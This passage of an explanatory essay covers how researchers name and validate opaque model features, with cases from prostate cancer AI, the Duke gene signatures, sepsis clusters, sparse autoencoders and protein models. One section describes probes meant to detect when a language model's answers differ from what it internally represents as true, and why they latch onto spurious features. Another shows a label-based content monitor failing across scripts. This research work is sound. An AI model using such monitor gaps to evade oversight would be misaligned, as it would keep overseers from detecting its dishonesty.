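| Positive | 543 | 14.4% | 4.0% | 0.34 (0.19–0.63) |
| Negative | 1,051 | 7.4% | 6.9% | 0.92 (0.59–1.43) |

A hazard ratio of 0.34 means that men who had hormone therapy developed metastases at about a third of the rate of men who did not. Doctors would have to treat about 10 marker-positive men to prevent one metastasis over 15 years. For marker-negative men, the best estimate is about 200.

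A clear result in one group and an unclear result in the other don't prove that the groups respond differently, since the unclear group may have had too few metastases to show an effect. An *interaction test* checks whether the two hazard ratios differ by more than chance would explain. Spratt and colleagues report P = 0.01 for this test. Artera's website lists P = 0.002 with the same hazard ratios, but its patient numbers add up to 1,719, more than the published analysis included.

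Anyone can check the published figure by hand. The natural logarithms of the two hazard ratios differ by

ln(0.92) − ln(0.34) = 1.0

and the intervals in the table imply a standard error of 0.38 for that difference. It is therefore about 2.6 standard errors from zero, which corresponds to P = 0.01. The company's 0.002 may come from an earlier analysis, but it doesn't fit these hazard ratios.

The random assignment also guards against a possible artefact in the training. Spratt and colleagues trained the second stage on two trials, one in which every man received hormone therapy and one in which none did. If the two trials had prepared their slides differently, the model could have learned that difference instead of the effect of the therapy. A score based on slide preparation would not be expected to identify the men who benefited in the third trial, where men with and without hormone therapy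 came from the same hospitals. A high AUC on more patients from the first two trials would not have ruled out this artefact.

The evidence is weaker for marker-negative men, who might go without hormones. Spratt and colleagues conclude that most intermediate-risk men in the trial did not benefit from hormones, but their data are less definite. Hormones lowered the 15-year risk of metastasis by an estimated 0.5 percentage points in marker-negative men, but the margin of error extends to 3.7 points, almost as large as the 3.9-point benefit across the whole trial. Deaths from prostate cancer were also slightly less common with hormones in this group (5.3% against 6.5%).

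The marker did not clearly identify men whose overall survival improved with hormone therapy (interaction P = 0.23). But 78% of the deaths had causes other than prostate cancer, which would obscure a difference in prostate cancer deaths.

Artera's researchers and their collaborators have tried the approach on other treatment decisions. AUANews' *ASCO 2023 Recap* (2023) reports an interaction P value of 0.04 for a second marker, which is meant to show who needs 28 months of hormones instead of four. Urology Times' *FDA grants de novo authorization to ArteraAI Prostate* (2025) covers men with high-risk cancer and reports that the hazard ratio for death from prostate cancer with the drug abiraterone was 0.42 in marker-positive men and 0.85 in marker-negative men. The hand calculation above gives a P value of about 0.05 for that difference. Both results are weaker than the first, but they point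 the same way.

Stored slides can't show how doctors and patients will act on the result. *A multicentre implementation trial of an Artificial Intelligence-driven biomarker* describes a plan to study this by giving men and their doctors the test report while they decide about hormone therapy. The trial uses one version of the model throughout.

### What the FDA asked for

On 31 July 2025, the FDA (2025) authorised a version called ArteraAI Prostate. The authorisation covers only prognosis, meaning a man's risk of metastasis and of death from prostate cancer within ten years. Doctors may consider the result when planning treatment, but the authorisation does not cover predicting who benefits from hormone therapy.

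This version also relies more on unnamed features. Its score comes from the slide images alone, and any clinical details the laboratory enters are only printed on the report. The score that Spratt and colleagues tested included the pathologist's Gleason grade, and Sayyid and Klaassen note that it relied heavily on it.

Artera separately sells the test that predicts benefit from hormone therapy, as a service from its own laboratory in Florida. The company states that the FDA has not cleared or approved this test. But US treatment guidelines recommend it, so doctors can order it to help decide whether to use hormone therapy, a decision the FDA's authorisation does not cover.

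The FDA relied on a study of 886 men at three American sites. The ten-year risk of metastasis was 28.1% in the high-risk category and 3.3% in the low-risk category, compared with 8.1% overall. The evidence on deaths was much more limited. A fuller copy of the FDA's review, hosted by Innolitics, shows that only 13 of the men died of prostate cancer within ten years. Only 72 of the 886 men were African American. Of the 36 African American men classified as low-risk, two developed metastases, for an estimated risk of 9.0% that could plausibly range from 1.3% to 26.3%.

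The FDA set conditions, called special controls, for this type of device. A manufacturer has to describe its training data, show that repeated measurements agree, and validate the device on patients who played no part in its development, with separate results for relevant groups. The label has to warn of situations where the device may fail. None of the conditions requires the manufacturer to say what the features represent or why they predict metastasis, and the FDA's published review doesn't address either point. The risks it lists are wrong results and users misinterpreting results.

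Some of the conditions address how the features arise. The original authorisation covers one scanner model, and Artera has to run agreed tests before adding another. This matters because scanner differences can leave traces in an embedding. In one check, three laboratories each scanned 52 samples five times, and the raw scores varied by no more than about 6% for any sample. The check covered scanning but not earlier steps such as staining.

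The FDA cleared a breast cancer version on 4 May 2026 as substantially equivalent to the prostate test, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). The breast test combines self-supervised image features with age, tumour size and whether the cancer has reached the lymph nodes. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a study of 1,271 patients, 81% of them from one site. An estimated 16.6% of the high-risk group and 2.8% of the low-risk group developed metastases within ten years.

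The breast review also shows that a small change in score can move a borderline patient across a cut-off. When three laboratories repeatedly scanned 50 tumours on the Philips scanner, most were put in the same risk group every time. But one tumour came out low-risk in 53% of scans and high-risk in 47%, even though its underlying score changed by only a few percent. The report gives doctors the score as well as the group, so they can at least see when a patient is close to the cut-off.

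### Attempts to find the biology

Esteva and colleagues made an early attempt to interpret the features. They sorted about 10 million squares of tissue into 25 clusters and showed a pathologist the 20 squares nearest the centre of each. The pathologist could describe what the squares in a cluster tended to have in common. But these descriptions cover typical examples from the 25 clusters, not the 128 numbers, and they don't show which clusters raise a patient's risk.

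Later researchers looked at where on the slide the model places most weight. Chen (2024) found that these weights correlated with proteins that mark prostate tumours and immune cells. Sutera, Shetty and colleagues, in *Interpreting the Model*, studied 187 men whose cancer had returned in a few places. Expert pathologists could see no difference between high-weight and low-weight regions, but gene activity differed. Some high-weight regions contained fast-dividing cancer cells, and extra copies of MYC, a gene that promotes growth, were more common in men with higher scores (48% against 25%).

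UroToday's *ASCO GU 2026* (2026) reports Shetty's conclusion that the signal is "not random or artifactual". The gene maps came from only six slides from four patients, though the wider comparisons used many more. They are good evidence that the score contains information about the tumour, but it could also contain other information, such as traces of the hospital. They also don't explain why marker-positive men respond better to hormones, and they may not account for everything the model detects in the tumour. In an article by Hardner (2025), a clinician, Dr Chua, says that the model and molecular tests each pick up features that the other doesn't.

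### The Duke gene signatures

Starting in 2007, Duke University enrolled more than 100 cancer patients in three trials that used gene signatures to help choose their chemotherapy. Nobody outside the original team could reproduce the signatures.

Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues had announced the markers in *Nature Medicine* in 2006. Using a standard panel of laboratory-grown cancer cells, they looked for the genes whose activity differed most between the cells each drug killed most easily and the cells that resisted it. They combined the activity of these genes into a weighted sum, much like a principal component, and calculated the same sum for a patient's tumour to predict whether the drug would work. The individual genes had names, but the combination didn't correspond to any known property of a tumour.

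Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, two of the statisticians who had re-examined the ovarian blood test, tried to repeat the work because doctors at their hospital wanted to use it. They published their first objections in 2007. In a longer paper in September 2009, they worked backwards from the published results to infer what the Duke team had done. Some gene lists were off by one row, so each entry named the gene next to the right one. Some test samples appeared more than once, occasionally with contradictory labels. For some drugs, the labels "sensitive" and "resistant" appeared to be swapped, which could have steered patients towards the drug least likely to help them.

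The signature for the drug cisplatin came with a plausible explanation. Cisplatin kills cells by damaging their DNA, and the Duke team pointed out that its signature included DNA-repair genes. Baggerly and Coombes could not get the software to select those genes, and two of the probes supposedly used to measure them weren't on the type of chip in the study. A reader who trusted the signature because its biology made sense would have been misled by the genes that had the least to do with the data.

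Duke stopped enrolling patients in October 2009 and asked outside experts to review the methods. It restarted the trials early in 2010 after a favourable review, but it had not shown the reviewers a new critique that Baggerly sent during the investigation. In July 2010, the newsletter *The Cancer Letter* reported that Potti had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes scholar. More than 30 statisticians also wrote to the director of the National Cancer Institute asking for the trials to stop. Duke suspended them again that month and ended them in November, when Potti resigned. Journals later retracted the main papers.

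Some of the problems were not honest mistakes. In 2015, the US Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had used false data. He wrote in one grant application that 6 of 33 patients had responded to a drug, when only 4 had enrolled and none had responded.

The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, reviewed the affair in *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012). It recommended that researchers:

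- confirm a new test on independent samples, and release the data and computer code behind it;
- fix every step of the calculation before validating the test for clinical use;
- carry out that validation in a certified clinical laboratory, and consult the FDA before using the test to direct treatment in a trial;
- then evaluate whether using the test helps patients, either in a new trial or on stored samples from a suitable old one.

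The committee didn't require a biological explanation before going ahead. Its safeguards would have exposed the Duke errors without anyone knowing what the signatures measured, because outsiders can run a fixed calculation and check whether it reproduces the results. Spratt and colleagues took much the same approach when they fixed their model and tested it on stored samples from a randomised trial.

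### Why random genes predict breast cancer

A gene signature can also predict correctly for reasons that have little to do with how researchers chose its genes. In 2011, David Venet, Jacques Dumont and Vincent Detours used data from 295 patients to compare 47 published signatures for breast cancer survival with randomly chosen sets of genes. Of the published signatures, 28 were not significantly better than random sets of the same size, and 11 did worse than the typical random set. A signature from a study of how laughing after a meal affects gene activity in blood was significantly associated with survival, as were more than 90% of random sets with over 100 genes.

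The reason is that fast-growing breast tumours tend to be more dangerous, and a large share of genes are slightly more or less active in fast-growing tumours. A single gene may be a poor guide to how fast cells are dividing, but combining many genes averages out the noise. Suppose each gene has a correlation r of 0.3 with cell division, and the rest of its variation is unrelated noise. The average of n such genes then has a correlation with cell division of

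r ÷ √(r² + (1 − r²)/n)

which is 0.3 for one gene, 0.71 for 10 and 0.95 for 100. Genes that become less active in dividing cells don't spoil this, because the method Venet and colleagues used gives them negative weights. Real genes also share other sources of variation, so the true figures would be less tidy.

To test this explanation, they built an index of cell division from the 1% of genes that most closely track PCNA, a protein that cells need to copy their DNA. After they adjusted the data for this index, both published and random signatures lost almost all of their association with survival.

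The predictions were real. A hospital could have used a random set of 100 genes to estimate a patient's outlook, although it would have learned roughly one thing from the 100 measurements. The mistake was in how researchers explained the predictions. A researcher who found that a signature taken from stem cells predicted survival might conclude that stem cells drive breast cancer, when almost any other genes would have predicted survival just as well. The finding also makes the link between the ArteraAI score and MYC less informative, because MYC promotes cell growth and many scores that predict metastasis might show the same link.

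It also sets a higher standard for a new marker. Beating chance means very little with data like these, so the marker has to outperform random markers and a simple measure of cell division.

### Sorting patients in intensive care

Intensive care doctors have reason to look for hidden groups among patients with sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), in which inflamed lungs fill with fluid. The criteria for both are broad enough to cover very different patients. Many treatments have failed in trials, possibly because they help some patients and harm others.

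In 2014, Carolyn Calfee and colleagues looked for groups of patients in data from two finished ARDS trials, which together had about 1,000 patients. They used *latent class analysis*, which assumes that each patient belongs to one of several hidden classes, each with its own typical values for every measurement. The program estimates those values and the probability that each patient belongs to each class. The researchers gave it measurements from the start of the trials, such as blood pressure and inflammatory proteins, but not data on who survived. A model with two classes fitted the data well in both trials. The researchers called the classes phenotypes 1 and 2, and "hypoinflammatory" and "hyperinflammatory" became the usual names later. About 30% of patients were in the hyperinflammatory class, and they died much more often.

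One of the two trials had compared lower and higher air pressure in the lungs between breaths. Calfee's group later repeated the analysis in a trial that compared generous and restricted fluids. Neither pressure nor fluid volume had made much difference to deaths overall, but each seemed to have opposite effects in the two classes.

| Treatment | Deaths, hypoinflammatory | Deaths, hyperinflammatory | Interaction P |
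|---|---|---|---|
| Lower pressure | 16% | 51% | 0.049 |
| Higher pressure | 24% | 42% | |
| Generous fluids | 18% | 50% | 0.004 |
| Restricted fluids | 26% | 40% | |

The pressure result could easily be a fluke. The result for fluids is stronger and would still be statistically significant after correcting for the number of trials examined. The evidence on statins is mixed. In one trial, simvastatin appeared to reduce deaths among hyperinflammatory patients from 45% to 32%, but in another, rosuvastatin showed no sign of working better in one class than in the other.

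As with the ArteraAI marker, the trials assigned treatments at random, so doctors' choices can't explain these differences. But the researchers found them by looking back at finished trials, and the apparent effect differed between the classes for some treatments and not others. A doctor can't infer from the fluid result that a new drug will also work differently in the two classes.

Christopher Seymour and colleagues took a similar approach to sepsis in 2019. They ran a version of k-means on 29 routine measurements from 20,189 patients in Pennsylvania and chose four clusters, which they named alpha, beta, gamma and delta. Within 28 days, 5% of alpha patients and 40% of delta patients had died. Delta patients are more likely to have liver trouble and very low blood pressure, but the cluster doesn't match any disease doctors already knew.

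The team then used data from earlier trials to simulate what would happen if a trial recruited a different mix of the four patient types. For one early treatment programme, changing the mix took the simulated trials from a more than 33% chance of showing benefit to a more than 60% chance of showing harm. This could explain why sepsis trials contradict each other. The simulations don't establish which patients should have the treatment, because they reuse small differences from the original trial.

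Another grouping hinted that a steroid might harm some sepsis patients. Researchers had clustered patients by gene activity in their white blood cells and called the groups SRS1 and SRS2. They then applied the groups to 176 patients from a finished trial. In SRS2, normally the healthier group, the odds of death were about eight times as high for patients who had received the steroid hydrocortisone as for those who hadn't. With so few patients, the true figure could have been anywhere from under 2 to about 40.

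Only new trials that sort patients before treating them can settle whether the groups should guide care. Such trials need a fast test, since the original ARDS analysis used dozens of measurements, some too slow for an emergency. Pratik Sinha, Calfee and colleagues showed in 2020 that three or four measurements, including one or two inflammatory proteins, could reproduce the two classes well. PANTHER, an international trial under way in 2026, sorts patients with respiratory failure into the two classes, then randomly assigns treatments, including simvastatin and the anti-inflammatory drug baricitinib, within each class.

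ImmunoSep, a trial that sorted patients without clustering, already has results, which were published in late 2025. Doctors used blood tests to find sepsis patients with either an overactive or an exhausted immune system, two conditions they could name and had drugs for. They gave each patient either the drug for their condition or a placebo. Organ function improved by the target amount in 35% of the 131 patients who received a matched drug, compared with 18% of the 145 on placebo, but there was no clear difference in deaths by day 28.

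## Can scientists give unnamed features a name, and does the name help?

Doctors who rely on an unnamed marker treat patients according to its output, but a scientist can use one more cautiously, as a hint about where to look. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher Duede (2022) argues that a model's opacity does no harm when the model only proposes an idea and people then test it by other means.

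Duede borrows an old distinction between the *context of discovery*, in which someone comes up with an idea, and the *context of justification*, in which they show that it is right. In one of his examples, from knot theory, mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometry was related to an algebraic property called its signature, but they had no formula. They trained a neural network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They worked out which three measurements most affected the network's predictions, proposed a formula, found counterexamples, corrected it and proved the result. Anyone can check the proof without knowing that a network helped find the formula.

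His other example is a network that predicted where aftershocks would strike, with an AUC of 0.85 compared with 0.58 for the best existing theory. Geophysicists then found that three known measures of stress accounted for nearly all the variation in its predictions. In 2019, Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched the network's accuracy with a model that had two parameters instead of 13,451. The network was far more complex than necessary, but this isn't evidence against the stress measures, because geophysicists can compare them with earthquakes directly.

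Researchers can also do the testing in a laboratory. In 2020, Jonathan Stokes, James Collins and colleagues trained a network on 2,335 molecules labelled by whether they stopped *E. coli* bacteria from growing. The network converts a molecule's structure into a list of numbers that nobody designed. The researchers used it to score about 6,000 existing drugs and drug candidates, then tested the 99 most promising in the laboratory. Of these, 51 stopped the bacteria from growing, compared with 2 of the 63 with the lowest scores. One of the 51, an abandoned diabetes drug that they renamed halicin, also cleared infections in mice. The researchers didn't need to know why the network gave halicin a high score, because the experiments showed that the drug killed bacteria.

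The researchers lost some laboratory time on the other 48 molecules. When a hospital acts directly on a model's output, the model's mistakes can harm patients, and Duede agrees that opacity matters there. He also thinks that good results on held-out data usually aren't enough to count as justification in most disciplines. Under his argument, researchers could use the invented hospital's cluster C as a lead, perhaps by asking a pharmacist to study its patients, but the argument doesn't extend to the nurse's phone calls.

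### How researchers look for a name

The obvious way to name a feature is to look at the cases where its value is highest. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language-model feature that is active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", which suggests mathematics. Another is active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", which suggests spelling mistakes.

Often the top cases seem to have nothing in common. One possible reason is *superposition*, in which a model uses a few numbers to keep track of many things. Suppose a model has only two internal numbers for three things, A, B and C. It can give each a direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

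A = (1, 0), B = (−½, √3/2), C = (−½, −√3/2)

The first number is hard to interpret by itself because it goes up with A and down with both B and C. But an analyst who knows the directions can work out what is present. To measure each thing, they multiply the two numbers by the matching numbers in its direction, add the products, and count a negative total as zero. If only A is present, this gives 1 for A and 0 for B and C. If A and B are both present, it gives ½ for each and 0 for C. If all three are present, they cancel out and each measures 0, so the method works only when few things are present at once.

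A *sparse autoencoder* is a small second network that tries to find such directions when nobody knows them. It rebuilds the model's internal list of numbers, x, as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction, and each f is the amount of that feature in the case at hand. The number of features, m, is usually much larger than the length of x. Training makes the following total as small as possible:

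(squared error in rebuilding x) + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

No f can be negative, so the second part is a penalty on every feature in use, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Most features therefore end up at zero in any one case. Rotating the features would usually leave more of them switched on, so the penalty favours some axes over others. This relies on an extra assumption, of the kind that Locatello's theorem requires, that the things the model represents are rare. If they aren't, the penalty may lead to the wrong axes.

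One model can have hundreds of thousands of features, so researchers usually have a language model write each label after looking at the cases that activate the feature most strongly. To test a label, they give it to another language model along with new cases and ask which ones will activate the feature. *C²R* (2026), for example, used 15 cases to write each label and 15 unseen ones to test it. Researchers can also test a label by changing the feature inside the original model. If a feature represents French, turning it up should make the model write more French.

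### Protein features missing from the database

Proteins are a good place to try naming features because biologists have already catalogued many of their parts. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, studied a small version of ESM-2, a model that learns by predicting hidden amino acids in protein sequences. The model represents each amino acid with 320 numbers at each of its six layers. They trained sparse autoencoders to expand these into 10,240 features per layer and compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a curated database.

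In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a known concept, such as a binding site, compared with at most 46 of the original numbers in any layer. When Simon and Zou scrambled the model's weights and repeated the procedure, they found hundreds of features for individual amino acids but none for the biological concepts. The matches therefore depended on what the model had learned.

What counts as a match depends on the scoring. One feature is active at just two positions in a region that is hundreds of amino acids long. It is always right, but it covers only 1.1% of the region. The standard F1 score, which combines accuracy and coverage, would be

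2 × 1 × 0.011 ÷ (1 + 0.011) = 0.02.

Simon and Zou instead measured coverage as the share of regions where the feature was active at least once. That share was 100%, which raises the score to 1.

Even with this generous scoring, Swiss-Prot accounted for fewer than 20% of the features. Some labels were missing from the database. For example, one feature marks a fixed position in a short pattern called the Nudix box. It was strongly active in a protein that had no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, but the researchers found the Nudix box listed for that protein in another database, InterPro. A different feature responds to a repeating coil that biologists already call a hexapeptide beta helix, although Swiss-Prot has no label for it. A third may mark where certain bacterial enzymes bind sugar, but nobody has yet confirmed those sites.

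Simon and Zou had the language model Claude write a description of each of 1,200 features and then predict how strongly new proteins would activate it. The typical correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72, and features that matched Swiss-Prot poorly did about as well as the rest. Claude also had database information about the new proteins, so the correlation reflects both the descriptions and what biologists already knew.

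The researchers also changed some features directly. Three of these features are active on glycine, an amino acid, when it appears in every third position, as in collagen. Turning them up at one glycine made the model more likely to predict another glycine three positions later. Turning up features for glycine in general affected the prediction only at that same position. This supports labeling the three features "repeating glycine" rather than just "glycine", but the researchers deliberately chose a simple case.

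In a follow-up, *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) checked more than 20 annotation sources and found at least 491 labels missing from CATH, a catalogue of protein structures. They also looked at unannotated proteins from unidentified microbes, where 615 of the 10,240 features consistently picked out similar shapes.

A feature may lack a name simply because the catalogue of known patterns is small. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that the main database of short motifs in complex organisms had only about 350 entries in 2025. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, compared features with the local shape of the protein chain instead, and found a statistically significant link for 94% of features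 in the last layer. But they warn that significance doesn't measure how well shape predicts a feature. A typical feature is active on about 1% of positions, so even a poor predictor can clearly beat chance. Shape may therefore describe many of the 94% only loosely.

Features that stay unnamed can still suggest experiments. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, propose using them to generate hypotheses about how proteins work. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* applies the idea to nanobodies, which are small antibodies. Features linked to heat resistance pointed to chemical bonds that biologists already knew about and to some amino acids whose role in heat resistance nobody had studied. A laboratory could test one of those amino acids by replacing it and measuring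 the temperature at which the nanobody unfolds.

### Chess concepts without words

People can sometimes learn a feature without having a word for it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman by playing against itself.

They looked for directions in AlphaZero's internal numbers that separated its preferred line of play from worse ones it had considered. They then kept only the candidate concepts that were teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checked whether that version then chose better moves in other such positions. To test whether it was new, they checked whether patterns in AlphaZero's own games explained it better than patterns in human games did.

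Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles, and all four did better. The teaching material was positions and moves, with no names for the concepts.

The journal version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes the human study as preliminary and small. The main study had no comparison group, so the players may have improved partly because they got used to AlphaZero's style or to the puzzles. A second group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would help separate these possibilities. The filters still make this stronger evidence than an appealing description would be, because a concept passed only if another program played better after learning it.

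### Fragment lengths and Alzheimer's disease

In early 2026, researchers named features that a medical model relied on. The model, Pleiades, belongs to the biotech company Prima Mente and analyses fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. Its developers used it to build a classifier for Alzheimer's disease from the blood of 81 people, about half of whom had the disease. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how Goodfire and Prima Mente then investigated what the classifier used.

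The team trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's last layer and calculated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all of them correlated strongly with the length of the DNA fragments. The researchers had expected the most important signal to be methylation, a chemical marking on DNA that earlier studies had linked to Alzheimer's.

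They then tested the name by building a new, simple classifier from fragment lengths alone. Seven length statistics in each of 354 regions of the genome gave 2,478 candidate measurements. They ran their selection procedure on 100 resampled versions of the training data and kept the 11 measurements it chose at least 90 times. On 25 people from another cohort, this classifier had an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.55 for one built from methylation. Combining both with a third kind of measurement raised the AUC to 0.84.

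With only 25 people, these figures are very uncertain. The 95% interval for fragment length runs from 0.56 to 0.95, and the one for methylation from 0.29 to 0.79. If the two errors were independent, the difference of 0.23 would be only about 1.4 standard errors. (Both classifiers were tested on the same people, so the errors probably aren't independent, but the published intervals can't show how much this matters.)

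The combined classifier did no better than guessing on a Parkinson's dataset, with an AUC of 0.51. Goodfire suggests that the signal may therefore be specific to Alzheimer's. But a classifier that relied on some quirk of the Alzheimer's samples would probably fail on Parkinson's samples too.

Fragment length has a name, but nobody has explained why it predicts the disease, and Goodfire acknowledges that it could reflect how the data were collected. The name at least makes that possibility easier to investigate. White blood cells left in a tube break down and release long pieces of DNA, so a laboratory can check whether patients' samples waited longer than the controls' before processing. It can also measure fragment lengths with different equipment. It would be hard to think of those checks for nine unnamed features.

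Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page calls the result "the first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering such a model, while the research post calls it an early proof of concept. It is unclear how much accuracy the simple version loses. The trade magazine GEN reported that Pleiades had an 89% success rate at detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, but a success rate across two diseases isn't comparable with an AUC for one.

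### The direction called truth

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues searched the internal activations of language models for a direction that separates true statements from false ones, without using labels for which were which. Such a direction could help detect when a model's answer differs from what it internally represents as true.

They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". A small classifier, called a probe, gives each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ for the first and p⁻ for the second. The method looks for a probe that makes this quantity small:

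(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second part stops the probe from giving every statement a probability of 0.5. Across six models and ten sets of questions, on average the probe was about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that many other features satisfy the same requirement. Any yes-or-no property of the question works, such as whether it contains the word "banana". Let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first part is then (h − h)² = 0, and the second is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always zero. This probe gets a perfect score, but its answer depends only on whether the question contains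 "banana".

The same thing happened in experiments. When Farquhar and colleagues randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each text, the method could find a probe that separated texts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, it could find a probe that tracked her opinion. They concluded that such methods seem to find whatever feature is most prominent.

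This doesn't make Burns and colleagues' accuracy figures wrong, since the most prominent feature often matched the truth on their questions. But naming the direction "truth" is dangerous if it is then used to check a model that is repeating a character's opinion, because the most prominent feature can then differ from the truth. To test the name, researchers need cases in which truth and the other candidates differ. Farquhar and colleagues expect that future unsupervised methods will still have trouble distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it is simulating knows.

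### How accurate are automatic labels?

Kim and colleagues point out that the language models that grade automatic labels have no known correct labels to compare them with. Different models can write contradictory labels for the same feature, and different scoring methods can rank those labels differently. Kim and colleagues treat agreement among three label-writing models and three scoring methods as a sign of reliability, but they acknowledge that the label-writing models may share biases.

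Graders seem fairly good at applying a label. In *C²R*, the grader's judgements matched people's 97.3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. But a grader can apply a label correctly even when the label is too broad. Suppose a feature is active only on citrus fruit and a language model labels it "fruit". If the test uses 50 texts about citrus and 50 random texts that never mention fruit, the label scores 100%, but it scores only 50% if the second 50 are about apples and bananas. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a test of this stricter kind, using texts where the feature is inactive but a similar one is active.

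Labels can also be too broad in ways nobody thinks to test. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used the fact that Serbian has two alphabets, Latin and Cyrillic, with a fixed rule for converting one to the other. Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian and picked out features active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian translation. Such features plausibly respond to meaning, and their labels described a topic without mentioning any language.

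The features failed to respond to the Serbian versions up to four times as often as to a reworded English sentence. They also missed the Cyrillic version up to 1.35 times as often as the Latin one, although the words were identical. Karne treats the size of the gap between languages as an upper bound because the selection favoured English and Russian, but this doesn't affect the comparison between alphabets. If a company used a feature labelled "violent content" to monitor messages, it could miss more violent messages in Serbian than in English, and it couldn't tell this from the label.

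*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that most of the variation in label scores comes from how researchers set up the labelling. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a sparse autoencoder can perform well even if its features are not reproducible. A label for a feature that may not reappear is of little use to an institution that plans to retrain its model.

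Images allow a more direct test. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compared features with concepts that people had marked in pictures, then used pairs of pictures that differed in only one attribute. If a feature stands for red wings, it should change when only the colour of the wings does. The study found that splitting a model into too many features could make them match the concepts less well, and that moderate numbers worked best.

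A label can also be right about what a feature goes with and still mislead people about causes. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, studied two models trained on gene activity in single cells. Between 29% and 59% of their features matched known biology, such as a group of genes that work together. But when tested on 48 genes that control other genes, the features reflected that control for only 5, even with data from several tissues. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), Kendiukhov compared the models' internal effects with the results of experiments that switched genes off. The two agreed on the direction of change 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Kendiukhov concludes that the models encode which genes tend to be active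 together. A drug company that used the labels to choose which gene to target would do little better than guessing.

### Putting the name to work

An institution can test a name by using it in place of the feature, as Goodfire did with fragment length. The nurse at the invented hospital noticed that most patients in cluster C went home with more than ten prescriptions. Suppose 1,200 of the 1,500 patients in C did, and so did 1,000 of the 8,500 patients outside it. The hospital can look up how many of those 1,000 came back.

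If 180 of them did, or 18%, having many prescriptions predicts a return even outside the cluster. The hospital could then try replacing the cluster with a prescription count, which any ward can make and which would find at-risk patients the cluster missed. The name would also help the hospital anticipate when to adjust the threshold. For example, if the pharmacy started combining several drugs into one pill, the count would fall without anyone getting healthier.

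If only 60 of the 1,000 came back, or 6%, their risk would be the same as that of other patients outside C. The name would then describe most of the patients in C, but not what makes them likely to return. A nurse who chose whom to phone based on prescriptions would make 1,000 calls to low-risk patients and skip 300 patients in C.

A name that hasn't been tested this way can still make people more confident. In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some with an irrelevant sentence about the brain. Non-experts found the bad explanations more satisfying with that sentence than without it. Hospital staff who hear cluster C called "the prescriptions group" may similarly feel they understand it. If they would phone the same patients whatever the charts showed, the name hasn't improved the decision, and it may lead them to overlook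 the 300 patients in the cluster who take fewer drugs.

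## What changes when a prediction is used to decide what to do?

Even if the invented hospital finds a good name for cluster C, it won't know whether a phone call keeps anyone from coming back. A forecast predicts what will happen to patients under the care they get now, but the hospital wants to change that care.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large American project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The researchers hoped hospitals could use the predictions to admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. One program produced readable rules, which showed that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others.

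*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains a real pattern in which pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher than average. A hospital that relied on the pattern to send them home would have taken away the care that had lowered their risk.

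The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the inputs. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew ways to correct it. They rejected the networks because the networks might have learned other patterns that the researchers had not spotted. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received more aggressive care and so looked low-risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern as well, but the researchers could find the weight on asthma and change it.

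Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer readable model on 14,199 patients from the project. The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, possibly for the same reason. The original researchers hadn't noticed either of these two patterns.

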